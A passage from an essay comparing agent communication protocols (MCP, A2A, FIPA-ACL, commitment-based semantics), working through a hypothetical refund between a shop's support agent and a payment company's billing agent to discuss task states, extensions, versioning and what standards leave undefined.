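As in MCP, a broken connection can cause problems. If the support agent gets no reply to its first request, it cannot tell whether a task exists. It can resend the message with the same `messageId`, but the specification allows the billing agent to check for duplicates without requiring it to, and a billing agent that doesn't check might pay the refund twice. Before resending, the support agent should call `ListTasks`, which returns the tasks it has permission to see, and look for one that matches the refund.

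### The states of a task

The protocol defines nine values for a task's state. The table leaves out their common prefix, `TASK_STATE_`.

| State | What it would mean for the refund | Group |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | The billing agent has acknowledged the request | Active |
| `WORKING` | It is processing the request | Active |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | It needs more information, such as the order number | Interrupted |
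| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | It needs a credential or an approval | Interrupted |
| `COMPLETED` | It reports that it has finished successfully | Terminal |
| `FAILED` | An error ended the work | Terminal |
| `CANCELED` | The work stopped before completion because of a cancellation | Terminal |
| `REJECTED` | The billing agent has decided not to make the refund | Terminal |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | The state is unknown | None |

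An interrupted task can continue once the client or someone else supplies what is missing, but sending another message to a terminal task produces an error. If the customer later wants her postage back too, the support agent must start a new task. It can reuse the `contextId` and refer to the old task in the `referenceTaskIds` field, which helps the billing agent connect the two.

Separate states for failure and rejection are useful because the two call for different responses. The support agent might retry a failed task in an hour, but if the task is rejected, it should tell the customer or pass the case to a human. The agent given the task may reject it at the start or later, but the status has no standard code for the reason, only an optional message.

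`AUTH_REQUIRED` covers cases such as a large refund that a manager at the shop must approve. The support agent can seek the approval, negotiate or refuse. If it is working for another agent, it can also pass the request to that agent. `CancelTask` may not stop the refund, because the billing agent only has to attempt the cancellation and may already have paid.

### Following a task that takes days

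Suppose a human colleague at the payment company needs two days to inspect the photograph. The support agent can poll by calling `GetTask` at regular intervals. Polling works even if the shop's firewall blocks all incoming requests, but it is wasteful. Polling every five minutes for two days takes 2 × 24 × 12 = 576 requests, nearly all of which would return nothing new.

With streaming, the client keeps one connection open and receives each change as it happens. The stream starts with the task, and status changes and new pieces of an artifact follow in order. If the connection breaks, the client can call `SubscribeToTask`, and it first receives the task's current state. MCP's July version has no such way to resume a reply. The A2A specification's general rules close a stream when the task reaches a terminal state, but its rules for the HTTP binding also close it when the task reaches an interrupted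 state. A client should therefore be ready to open a new stream after it answers a question.

Push notifications need no open connection. The shop registers a web address, known as a webhook, and the billing agent sends an HTTP request there when the task changes. This suits a two-day wait best, provided the shop has a server the payment company can reach. The billing agent must try to deliver each notification at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures and may deliver the same notification twice. A careful client would still poll occasionally in case a notification is lost.

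### What the handover leaves out

A2A has no standard field for much of what the support agent's request contains. For example, the reason for the refund, that the jacket arrived torn, is a sentence in a text part. A payment company may treat damaged goods differently from a change of mind, but the billing agent has to infer from the wording which one applies.

A2A also has no field for limits on the work. The client can set which output formats it accepts, where notifications should go, how much history it wants back and whether the call returns at once. None of these lets the shop cap the refund at 40 euros, set a deadline or forbid the billing agent to hand the job to someone else.

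The client also has no standard way to attach a test of success. The billing agent sets `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` on its own judgement, and the protocol has no operation for accepting or disputing the result. In one of the specification's examples, the client requests output in a particular structure by putting a JSON Schema into the metadata of a message's text part. The client could use such a schema to check that the receipt has an amount, but not that the money reached the customer.

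Finally, A2A has no field for who is responsible for the result. The card may name the organisation that provides the agent, and the credentials identify the caller, but neither determines who bears the loss if the billing agent refunds the wrong person.

Developers can add such fields through extensions. The billing agent lists an extension in its card under a unique address and can mark it as required. The client then names the extensions it wants in the `A2A-Extensions` header. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) names the Agent Payment Protocol (AP2) and the Universal Commerce Protocol as examples of protocols built on A2A's extension model. Ghumare describes the payment authorization layer as running beside A2A instead of inside it. A client that supports only A2A's core cannot rely on any of these additions.

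The shop could also write `"max_amount": 40` in the free-form metadata that A2A allows on every message, but the core protocol doesn't define that key, so the billing agent may ignore it. For many refunds, a plain sentence such as "no more than 40 euros" is enough, since a language model can read it. But the ordinary software around the model cannot easily enforce or audit a limit that exists only in prose.

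### From version 0.3 to 1.0

Most of what changed in version 1.0 concerns how A2A writes things down. Under 0.3, a text part carried a label for its own type:

```json
{"kind": "text", "text": "The order number is J-20881."}
```

In 1.0 the label is gone, and the name of the field shows the type:

```json
{"text": "The order number is J-20881."}
```

Version 1.0 renamed the method `message/send` to `SendMessage` and the state `working` to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. It also replaced the card's single `url` with the list of interfaces, added `ListTasks`, and specified exactly how to sign a card. Ghumare's summary lists the rejected and authorization-required states as new in 1.0 too, but A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, an earlier guide from the project, already included both.

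The stated reasons for dropping the label are to bring the JSON-RPC and gRPC forms closer together and to make it easier to generate code from the definitions. These are sensible aims, but a program that expects `kind` cannot read the new parts. Two maintainers, in their talk description for AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), call the breaking changes unavoidable. The choice of notation was arbitrary, since either would have worked, but everyone who had built on the old one had to rewrite their code or add a translation layer.

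A2A handles version differences between agents through the card and a request header. A client must send `A2A-Version: 1.0` with each request, and an agent treats a request without the header as version 0.3. The agent then either follows the rules of the requested version or returns `VersionNotSupportedError`. Compatibility depends only on the first two numbers of the version, so a correction numbered 1.0.1 would not affect it.

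A payment company that wants to serve old and new clients can list each binding twice, once for each version. But a client that strictly follows 0.3 looks for the old `url` field and may not be able to read the list. A card could contain both the `url` field and the list, since programs should ignore fields they don't recognise.

Developers don't have to write the translation themselves. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released* describes a developer kit that serves both versions from one server and routes each request to the right version. Such kits matter because the versions will probably coexist for some time. The JavaScript kit reached 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification, and Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documents a service that publishes 0.3 cards. The specification warns clients that need the latest features against falling back automatically to an older version,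 because they could silently lose those features.

### Where A2A and MCP overlap

MCP's Tasks extension covers some of the same ground. In both protocols the receiving side decides whether a request becomes a task and generates the identifier, and the client can poll for progress. They differ in several other respects:

| | A2A task | MCP Tasks extension |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the standard | Core | Optional extension |
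| What starts the work | A message, which may be free text | A tool call with arguments under a declared schema |
| States | Nine, including rejection and waiting for authorization | Five |
| Further input from the client | The agent may accept messages while the task is open | Answers to the server's questions |
| Output | Artifacts | The result of the tool call |
| Listing of tasks | `ListTasks` | None |

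The last row follows from how each protocol identifies callers. MCP's maintainers dropped the method for listing tasks when they removed sessions. An A2A agent, however, must check the caller's credentials against its declared requirements and list only the tasks the caller may see.

Given this overlap, a shop could try to do without A2A. The payment company would offer a tool named `request_refund` that calls its billing agent. The Tasks extension would handle the two-day wait, and the tool's schema would define the field names that A2A leaves open. The shop's developers, who already use MCP for the order lookup, would have one fewer protocol to maintain.

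This would work, but it fits the refund less well. Under MCP's elicitation, the question about the order number would go to the customer, although the support agent already knows the answer. The billing agent could instead end the call with an error saying that the number is missing, and the support agent's model could call the tool again. Without a rejected state, the billing agent would also have to explain a refusal inside an ordinary result, in whatever form its developer chose.

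There is little evidence from practice. The blog post *A2A vs MCP in 2026* describes a team that connected five customer-support agents through MCP alone. The coordinating agent could call the others as tools, but responses were slow and errors were hard to trace. When the billing agent failed, the coordinator either retried forever or gave up silently. The story is unverified, and the team may simply have handled errors badly. A2A would not have fixed that by itself because, like MCP, it doesn't specify how often a client should retry.

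The A2A project's guide, *A2A and MCP*, recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, as one would expect from its sponsors. Independent guides recommend A2A in fewer cases. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* recommends adopting MCP first, because it is more mature, and adding A2A when work crosses between agents or organisations. *A2A vs MCP* adds that agents inside one codebase may need no agent protocol, since they can call each other's functions directly.

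If the payment company's software pays every refund request that meets fixed conditions, an MCP tool is simpler and has clearer inputs. A2A is worth the extra work if the billing agent may turn the request down, wait for a human, or ask questions that the support agent can answer.

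## The case for fixing only the form of exchanges

MCP has no built-in way to state a currency, and A2A has no field for a refund's reason or maximum amount. The designers left much of this out on purpose. They think a standard should specify the format of messages, how parties find each other and the states a task can be in, while the companies that run the agents should decide what the messages mean, when to agree to a request and which policies to follow.

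In the Linux Foundation press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), Luca Muscariello of Cisco calls A2A "the syntactic layer" of communication between agents and expects richer semantics to follow. The release also credits A2A with a "common semantic model". Both descriptions are partly right, because `TASK_STATE_REJECTED` means the same to every party, but A2A does not define what would justify a rejection.

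### Why the designers want a small standard

Rival payment companies can easily agree on a field name, because no shop chooses a payment company for its field names. Agreeing on refund policy is harder. One company may pay for a torn jacket without seeing a photograph while another requires two, and each may advertise its policy. A standard that defined "damaged" would require at least one of them to change its policy.

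Google lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members of the A2A project, although several of them compete with Google and with each other. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Gary Lerhaupt of Salesforce says he was amazed at how quickly the industry aligned around MCP and A2A. This fits the case for fixing only form, but it doesn't show that the same companies would have refused a richer standard. Payments are a partial counterexample, because competitors within that single trade can evidently agree on some meanings. The payment protocol AP2 defines roles such as merchant and payment processor, and the Linux Foundation counts more than 60 organisations behind it.

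Another argument is that language models can read ordinary prose. Earlier standards for software agents, such as KQML and FIPA's, prescribed a formal vocabulary, whereas Surapaneni and colleagues wanted agents to collaborate in "their natural, unstructured modalities". Model Context Protocol's *Design Principles* also says, "Models improve faster than protocols evolve." If the MCP maintainers added a field because current models misread some kind of request, later models might read it correctly, but everyone would still have to support the field.

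This is persuasive for the torn jacket, since a capable model can tell from a sentence that the goods were damaged. It is less persuasive for the refund of "40", because if nothing in the exchange states a currency, even a better model can only make a better guess or ask.

The argument may also count against fixing even the form. According to *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025), language models now handle existing interfaces, including ordinary websites, so well that connecting services has become much cheaper and "effectively unavoidable". A model that can work with any interface would hardly need a standard format. The best reply is that much of the software handling these messages is not a language model. A load balancer needs the tool's name in a fixed place, and an accounting program needs to find the refund's identifier. But the accounting program also needs the amount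 and currency in fixed places, so this reply weakens the case for fixing only the form.

Another reason is to protect trade secrets. Caballar and Stryker point out that A2A's opacity helps protect intellectual property. This is a good reason to hide how the billing agent reaches a decision, but not to leave the decision itself vague. The payment company could promise that "accepted" means it will pay within five days and still keep its fraud checks secret.

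The best-supported argument, given MCP's history, is that a small core is easier to implement and change. MCP's design principles describe every addition as a permanent commitment and extra work for those who write clients. Removing features is slow, as Roots, Sampling and Logging show. The MCP proposal for a deprecation policy reports that large implementers called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

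In *MCP Is Growing Up*, Jones (2026), a vice president of the Agentic AI Foundation, welcomes the narrower scope. She thinks MCP works best when it defines the contract between client and server and leaves surrounding concerns to systems that already handle them. She concedes that removing Sampling has a drawback, because servers that connect directly to a model provider may be harder to move to another.

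### How far the end-to-end argument applies

A well-known principle of network design seems to support the same view. Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), argue that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. Building those functions into the network as well may then add little benefit for the effort.

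"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses a file transfer from host A to host B as its main example. The network may lose or alter part of the file, but the disk may also misread it, the software may copy it wrongly, and either computer may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would remove only the first danger. The application therefore has to check the whole file at the end, for instance by comparing checksums (short numbers calculated from the file's contents) from both hosts. With that check in place, extra reliability in the network can improve speed but isn't needed for a correct result.

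The paper's example of duplicate messages applies well to the refund. Even if A2A guaranteed to deliver every message exactly once, the support agent could crash after sending its request, restart and send a new one for the same jacket. Both messages would be valid. Only the payment company's software, which has a record that it already refunded PAY-7713, could identify the second request as a mistake, so the company needs that check with or without the guarantee.

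The comparison is weaker as an argument against shared meanings. Saltzer and colleagues were deciding whether to put a function in the network or in the applications that use it. MCP and A2A are rules for the applications themselves, so a richer standard would also put meaning at the ends. The dispute is over whether the two ends should agree on that meaning in advance. The file transfer example suggests that they sometimes must, since a checksum is useless unless both hosts calculate it the same way. The end-to-end argument is therefore a good reason to keep refund policy out of the gateways between the two companies, but not a reason to leave the currency of "40" undefined.

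Saltzer and colleagues present their argument as a guideline and warn that designers must identify the end points carefully. In the refund, the end point could be the billing agent, the company that runs it or the customer. If it is the customer, the decisive check is whether the 40 euros reached her account, and neither protocol includes that check.

The two hosts also serve the same goal, an accurate copy of the file. The shop and the payment company, however, may have conflicting interests, and a party that profits from an error has little reason to look for it. Rickard recounts in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* that Clark returned to the subject in 2000 because many people on the internet might not have each other's interests at heart.

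### How extensions let the core grow

Both protocols allow anyone to add what the core leaves out. Suppose the payment company wants to let shops cap a refund. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, it names its extension with a domain that it owns, written backwards. A client that supports the extension lists it among its capabilities in every request:

```json
"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
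  "extensions": {
    "com.example.payments/refund-limit": {}
  }
}
```

The empty braces mean that the extension has no settings. The server lists its own extensions in its reply to `server/discover`, and the two sides can use those that appear in both lists. Extensions are off until a developer turns them on. If only one side supports an extension, that side must fall back to the core protocol, or reject the request if the extension is mandatory.

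Domain names keep two companies from accidentally using the same name for different extensions, and no committee has to approve each name. Companies can still write different extensions for the same purpose.

In A2A, the identifier is a web address, and the billing agent declares the extension in the `capabilities` object of its Agent Card:

```json
"extensions": [{
  "uri": "https://payments.example.com/ext/refund-limit/v1",
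  "description": "Lets a shop cap the amount of a refund.",
  "required": false
}]
```

The support agent repeats the address in its `A2A-Extensions` header and puts the limit in the request's metadata:

```json
"metadata": {
  "https://payments.example.com/ext/refund-limit/v1/max_amount": 40
}
```

This key has a published definition, unlike a bare `"max_amount"`. If the card set `required` to true, the billing agent should reject any request that did not activate the extension. The A2A Project's *Extensions in A2A* advises developers to reserve this setting for extensions fundamental to an agent's function and security, because it excludes every client that doesn't support them.

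The shop has no matching power, because an agent may ignore an extension that it does not support. The agent should list the activated extensions in its reply, but by then it may have paid the refund without the limit. The support agent therefore has to read the other agent's card first and send nothing if the extension is missing. Even that may not be enough if messages between the companies pass through another program. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes a gateway that can strip A2A extensions from messages.

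A2A extensions may not add fields to the core objects or new values to the list of task states. A payment company that wants to report "waiting for fraud check" has to leave the task in `TASK_STATE_WORKING` and put the detail in metadata. Clients without the extension can still read the state, although they miss the reason for the delay.

When an A2A extension changes in a way that breaks existing programs, it needs a new address, such as one ending in `/v2`, and an agent must not substitute a different version. MCP used to require a new identifier too. Under its current lifecycle rules, the identifier normally stays the same, and an extension still in development should declare a revision so the two sides can detect a mismatch.

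Extensions are also a testing ground for MCP's core. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP Extensions* (2026) says that a popular implementation can signal that the specification needs the feature. An extension normally begins as experimental, goes through a beta stage and then becomes stable or enters the core. To become stable, it needs a test scenario and two independent implementations that work together, one for the client and one for the server. Meeting this requirement shows that the text is clear enough for independent developers to implement, but two implementations are far too few to establish a convention.

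### When two compliant agents share too little

The drawback of this arrangement is that two agents can both follow the standard and still have no useful extension in common. Suppose that five groups publish refund-limit extensions and each company supports two of them, chosen at random. The payment company could pick any of ten pairs, and three of those pairs avoid both of the shop's choices, so the probability that the two companies share no refund-limit extension is 3/10. In practice companies tend to copy popular choices, which makes a mismatch less likely. But once nearly everyone expects a particular extension, it is effectively required, even if the standard calls it optional.

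Arcade, which sells an MCP gateway, gives an example involving MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server display its own interface inside the client. A developer builds a tool that drafts an email and shows it to the user before sending. The preview works in Claude, but someone whose client lacks the extension never sees it, because support is optional. Arcade expects rival clients to introduce competing extensions for the same features. The company has a commercial interest in that forecast, but the example does not depend on the forecast being right.

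The MCP project tries to keep such failures mild. A server with a graphical interface should still return useful text, and the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers says that an extension "must not be the only way the server is usable". This works well for conveniences, such as a chart that can also appear as a table, but badly for protections. Without the refund-limit extension, refunds have no limit unless the shop enforces one another way.

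Even the way to activate an extension can change. A2A's activation header was once called `X-A2A-Extensions`, and the specification for A2UI, an A2A extension for user interfaces, still gives the old name. A developer who follows that specification may send a header that a newer agent does not recognise.

### Endorsement and use

If rivals accept a small standard more easily, they should have accepted these two quickly. The published figures suggest they did, though all the figures come from the projects and their sponsors.

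| Figure | Date | Published by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP: close to 500 million a month | July 2026 | The MCP project | Downloads of the main developer kits |
| A2A: more than 50 | April 2025 | Surapaneni and colleagues | Technology partners at the launch |
| A2A: more than 150 | 9 April 2026 | Linux Foundation | Organisations supporting the standard |
| A2A: more than 100 | 16 April 2026 | Google | Technology companies supporting the project |
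| A2A: roughly 25,000 | August 2026 | Ghumare | Stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-hosting site GitHub |

The two totals from April 2026 were announced a week apart. Google may have counted only technology companies, but neither announcement defines "supporting".

Products with A2A built in are better evidence than endorsements. According to the Linux Foundation, Microsoft has added it to Azure AI Foundry and Copilot Studio, and Amazon to Bedrock AgentCore Runtime. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) record a move from version 0.3 to 1.0 on 3 August 2026. These products make A2A available to many companies, but they don't show how many use it. The Linux Foundation also reports production deployments in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but it doesn't name a company that runs one or say how many tasks they have completed.

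Companies that use MCP include Supabase and the consultancy Emerton Data. Mohamed Khalfallah, a partner at Emerton, told TechTarget that his firm uses MCP heavily but does not yet use A2A much, because it automates one process at a time for its clients. Matthias Zieger of the software company Digital.ai said that big enterprises were still in the very early phases and looking for single use cases.

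The Information's undated *Panel Recap* contains a similar report from Zhang of Decagon, which sells a customer-support agent. Zhang said that most projects in which several agents handle jobs such as disputing a charge were still pilots, and that agents mostly coordinated through traditional programming interfaces. These are a few practitioners' impressions, but disputing a charge is very similar to requesting a refund. If such jobs are mostly still pilots, the many endorsements of A2A are little evidence about whether companies can safely leave the meaning of a refund request to their agents.

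## The case for fixing meaning and commitments as well

Computer scientists tried to standardise the meaning of agents' messages decades before MCP. They drew on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that studies what people do by speaking, such as promising or ordering. In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2012) give the example of "the door is open", which a speaker can use to inform, to request or to promise. The listener should respond differently in each case.

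The same difference matters for the refund, because "40 euros to the customer" could be the billing agent's report of a payment or its promise to make one. A2A has no field to show which one it is. The older languages showed this with a performative, a label on each message for the kind of act the sender is performing.

### KQML and FIPA's communicative acts

Researchers developed KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, in the early 1990s, with performatives such as ask, tell and reply. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities registered in Geneva, then produced its own agent communication language, FIPA-ACL. It was part of the specifications that FIPA (1997) approved at a meeting in Munich. The later standard from FIPA (2002) defines 22 communicative acts, and seven of them would cover most of what can happen in a refund:

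| Act | What the sender conveys |
|---|---|
| `request` | It wants the receiver to perform an action |
| `agree` | It intends to perform the action once a stated condition holds |
| `refuse` | It cannot perform the action, for a stated reason |
| `propose` | It will perform an action on certain conditions, if the receiver wants it to |
| `inform` | A statement is true |
| `failure` | It tried to perform the action and did not complete it |
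| `not-understood` | It could not interpret what the other agent did |

This vocabulary would remove the ambiguity in a reply such as "accepted". An agent would send `agree` to state that it intends to pay, and a different message to acknowledge receipt.

Suppose the billing agent now reports that it has paid:

```lisp
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name billing)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name support))
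  :content "((refunded PAY-7713 40 EUR))"
  :ontology shop-refunds
  :language fipa-sl
  :in-reply-to refund-1)
```

The content is a statement, which can be called φ. The `:language` line names the logical notation, and the `:ontology` line names the vocabulary in which somebody has defined "refunded". With i for the billing agent and j for the support agent, FIPA defines `inform` by two formulas:

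```text
Feasibility precondition:  B_i φ  and  not B_i (Bif_j φ or Uif_j φ)
Rational effect:           B_j φ
```

B_i φ means that the billing agent believes it has made the refund. The rest of the precondition means that it does not think the support agent already has a view on whether φ is true, either a firm belief (Bif_j φ) or a leaning without certainty (Uif_j φ). The rational effect, or purpose of the message, is for the support agent to come to believe φ too. FIPA does not guarantee this effect, because it depends on how far the support agent trusts the billing agent.

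Under this definition, an agent that reports a refund it knows it has not made breaks the standard, even if its message has perfect syntax. But the definition of `inform` does not specify what "40" means. The two companies would still have to agree on an ontology for that.

### The contract net

The contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, fixes a whole pattern of interaction. A manager announces a task, contractors bid for it, and the manager awards it to one of them. Suppose the shop wants a courier to collect the torn jacket and asks three companies. With FIPA's acts, the exchange could run as follows:

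1. The support agent sends each courier a `cfp` (call for proposals) to collect a parcel by Friday for less than 10 euros.
2. Two couriers answer with `propose`, at 6 and 8 euros, and the third sends `refuse`.
3. The support agent sends `accept-proposal` to the cheaper courier and `reject-proposal` to the other.
4. The chosen courier reports the result with `inform` or `failure`.

This takes 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 messages, and the possible replies at each step are known in advance. The support agent could ask the same couriers over A2A, but its model would have to interpret "we could do it for 6 euros" as either a firm offer or an estimate.

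Fixing the pattern also limits what the parties can express. FIPA's formal definition of `cfp` covers only proposals with a single open parameter, such as the price, so it doesn't cover a courier's offer of 6 euros for Friday or 9 euros for tomorrow morning. The pattern is less arbitrary than a field name, because it lets the manager compare all the bids while each courier sees only its own.

### Why an outsider cannot check a belief

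Suppose the billing agent sends the `inform` message above, but the customer never gets her money. If the payment company's records wrongly showed a completed payment, the agent believed φ and complied with FIPA's definition. If the agent knew no payment had been made, it violated the definition. The shop receives the same message in both cases and has no access to the agent's beliefs.

FIPA acknowledged in its 2002 standard that conformance testing "is not a problem which has been solved", and a footnote excludes cases where an agent might prefer to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information. A rule against insincere messages is of limited use to the shop if nobody can tell when an agent has broken it.

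Michael Wooldridge tried to make the rule testable in *Verifying That Agents Implement a Communication Language*, which defined a language whose semantics would make verification "a realistic possibility". Huget and Wooldridge (2004) later applied model checking, which automatically tests whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a logical specification. They used a programming language that explicitly represents agents' beliefs, desires and intentions.

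This is only a partial answer, because the checker needs the agent's program as well as its messages, and the payment company is unlikely to give the program to every shop. A billing agent built on a language model would be even harder to check, since the model has no explicit list of beliefs to compare with FIPA's formula and is far too large for an exhaustive search.

### Commitments in place of beliefs

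The computer scientist Munindar Singh proposed a different basis for meaning. *Agent Communication Languages* (Singh 1998) calls for a shift from the individual agent to social interaction. It argues that communication is inherently public, and so bases the meaning of messages on the agents' social context. In a later essay, Singh credits Cristiano Castelfranchi with helping to develop and popularise this social view and identifies commitments as its central idea.

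A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result. Researchers commonly write it as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). The courier's bid creates this one:

```text
C(courier, shop, shop awards the job by noon,
  courier collects the jacket by Friday for 6 euros)
```

Later events change its status:

| Event | Status of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The courier bids | It exists but depends on the award |
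| The shop awards the job at 11:00 | The courier now owes the collection unconditionally |
| The courier collects the jacket on Thursday | The courier has discharged it |
| Friday passes without a collection | The courier has violated it |

Anyone with the messages and a reliable record of the collection can work out the status without knowing what the courier's agent believed. In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason why many newer approaches prefer social semantics to definitions based on mental states. Commitments are also compatible with A2A's opacity.

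The records can still be incomplete or disputed, so the companies also have to agree on what counts as proof. A commitment makes it possible to identify a breach but doesn't provide a remedy, so the shop would still need a contract it can enforce or another payment company to turn to.

Chopra and Singh go further and reject the fixed list of performatives. They argue that one broad meaning for each act rarely suits a particular application, so developers add further meaning and leave it undocumented. They would let each application define its own messages by the commitments those messages create. A refund standard might have a message called "refund approved" that always creates a duty to pay. *The Design of Communicative Act Libraries* (2010) also finds FIPA's generic acts too limited for specific applications, but proposes adding specialised libraries, such as one for giving advice.

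### Why the older standards saw limited use

Complaints from the time show that the languages did not make agents interoperable. Singh reported in 1998 that proprietary systems had used them for years, yet agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, could not communicate. Wooldridge called the lack of interoperability perhaps the biggest obstacle to wider industrial use of agents.

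Under FIPA's rules, an agent that implements one of the 22 communicative acts must follow its definition. But the only act every compliant agent has to implement is `not-understood`, which reports that the agent did not understand a message. Two agents could therefore both meet the standard and have only that act in common.

Some software also adopted FIPA's syntax without its semantics. JADE is a platform for building FIPA agents, but according to the programmer's guide to one of its add-ons, the platform did not explicitly take the language's semantics into account. The add-on introduced checks, for example to stop an agent from sending an `inform` whose content was an action instead of a statement. Without the add-on, a developer could label a message `inform` and give it whatever meaning the application needed.

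Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Beyond Message Passing*, a later survey of agent protocols. They argue that relying on handcrafted ontologies made KQML and FIPA-ACL rigid and hard to connect to web services. They give similar reasons for the limited adoption of the contract net, including its complexity and the effort of maintaining ontologies.

These causes are plausible, but the survey has no adoption figures and no account from a company that tried the standards and gave up. The JADE guide also complicates the explanation, because developers who ignored the formal semantics avoided its full burden. Few companies at the time may have had agents that needed to deal with unfamiliar agents, in which case even an excellent standard would have been little used.

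The history is therefore weak evidence against fixing meaning today. Some of the work has probably also become easier, since a language model can draft an ontology or match one company's field names to another's. But the verification objection is no weaker, and it is a reason to fix commitments rather than beliefs.

### What the 2026 survey found

Yuan and colleagues compare 18 protocols on nine criteria in three layers. The communication layer covers the delivery of messages, the syntactic layer covers their structure, and the semantic layer covers whether both sides understand them in the same way. Each protocol gets one of three marks per criterion, for explicit, partial, or little or no support. The marks for MCP and A2A are:

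| Layer | Criterion | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Transport | Explicit | Explicit |
| Communication | Streaming | Explicit | Explicit |
| Communication | Security | Partial | Explicit |
| Syntactic | Schema | Explicit | Explicit |
| Syntactic | Lifecycle | Partial | Explicit |
| Syntactic | Error handling | Explicit | Explicit |
| Semantic | Clarification | Little or none | Explicit |
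| Semantic | Context alignment | Little or none | Explicit |
| Semantic | Verification | Little or none | Partial |

Clarification means resolving an ambiguous request, context alignment means keeping a shared understanding of the situation, and verification means checking that plans and results match what the sender intended. Across the 18 protocols, the survey finds that communication is relatively mature, syntax is fairly strong, and semantic support is "sparse and uneven". Only a few protocols, including A2A, have relatively explicit support for any of the semantic criteria.

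The survey's main example is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield." A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Massachusetts. A protocol can deliver this sentence in valid JSON without helping the receiving agent choose the right city.

Yuan and colleagues contradict themselves about A2A. Early in the survey, they write that current protocols have no built-in mechanism for this kind of repair, and they list A2A among those that don't specify how to negotiate meaning. Later they give A2A full marks for clarification and use it to illustrate a successful repair of the Springfield request. Both descriptions are partly right, because A2A gives the agent a way to ask for clarification but doesn't specify when it should.

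Some of the marks also look doubtful. MCP gets the lowest mark for clarification, although elicitation lets a server ask the user for missing information. The survey credits Agent Cards with clear input and output definitions for each capability, but a skill in A2A 1.0 has only media types and plain-language descriptions. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the marks are judgements based mainly on specifications and stated design goals. The marks do not measure how often agents misunderstand each other.

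The broader finding is better supported than the individual marks. When a protocol doesn't settle meaning, developers have to do so in prompts, adapters and extra checks. Predoaia and colleagues' software is a small example. They built the same system over MCP and over A2A. One agent turns a written description into a formal model of what it describes, a second checks the formal model's syntax with a parser, and a third uses a language model to check whether the formal model fits the description. The developers had to design that last check themselves for both versions.

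### What a clarifying question leaves unsolved

Defenders of a small standard can reply that language models can already request clarification. A2A has an input-required state for this purpose, and in the refund example the billing agent used it to request the order number. An agent booking a flight to Springfield could do the same, so no committee would have to list every city name shared by several places.

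This works when the agent detects the ambiguity. The billing agent detected that the order number was missing, but an agent that has always worked in cents may read "40" as 40 cents without asking. If 1,000 requests omit the currency and the agent detects the problem in 980, it may pay the wrong amount in the other 20. If the standard required a currency field, ordinary software could reject all 1,000 before the model read them, although it could not detect that the shop had entered the wrong currency.

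An answer may also contain terms that the two companies define differently. Yuan and colleagues give "high-risk" and "non-performing loan" as examples. If the billing agent asks whether the refund is high-risk and the support agent says no, they may be using different thresholds. The exchange looks successful, so neither agent has a reason to ask again.

A promise in ordinary language can also be ambiguous. If the billing agent writes "the customer should have her money by Monday", the support agent may mistake a forecast for a commitment. Yuan and colleagues warn that language models can misclassify such statements, leaving the two sides with different views of the task's status. The agents could clarify this with another question, but the shop's accounting software still couldn't find the deadline and check whether the payment company had met it. If the companies then disagree, neither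 protocol has a rule for escalating the dispute.

These problems do not call for a complete theory of meaning in the core protocol. A trade could define the few terms that software needs to check. Zhu and colleagues' proposal for laboratory instruments does this for measurements, since every result must have a physical unit, a calibration reference and a statement of uncertainty. A payment extension for A2A could similarly define a commitment to refund. The following example is hypothetical:

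```json
"metadata": {
  "https://payments.example.com/ext/refund-commitment/v1": {
    "debtor": "payments.example.com",
    "creditor": "shop.example.com",
    "condition": "order J-20881 confirmed",
    "payment_ref": "PAY-7713",
    "amount": 40,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "due": "2026-10-12T18:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The billing agent could still explain its decision in ordinary language. The shop's software would read the amount, currency and deadline from the metadata, and a bank record could show whether the payment company had met the deadline. The extension would have to state when the metadata creates a binding commitment and whether the agent has the authority to make one, or the fields would be as ambiguous as the sentence they replace.

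This design is close to that of Chopra and Singh, who proposed defining each application's messages by the commitments they create. It also eases a tension Singh described in 1998 between a common standard and the dialects different users need. A2A's core would remain the same for everyone, and each trade could write its own extension.

Some parts would be easier to agree on than others. A currency field takes either company very little effort and protects both from mistakes. A binding deadline mainly benefits the shop, and a payment company that is often late has good reason to prefer looser wording such as "should have her money by Monday".

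## The case for letting agents settle their own conventions

A standard can specify only the terms that somebody foresees. Suppose the shop begins to rent out jackets by the month, and a customer returns hers after ten days. The shop owes her a partial refund, but no published refund extension has a field for part of a month. The shop could wait for a new version of the extension, or its support agent could agree on terms directly with the billing agent.

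Supporters of the third view want agents to settle many such terms themselves. Agents might negotiate a protocol when they need one, or a convention might arise from repeated interactions without negotiation.

### Negotiating a protocol with Agora

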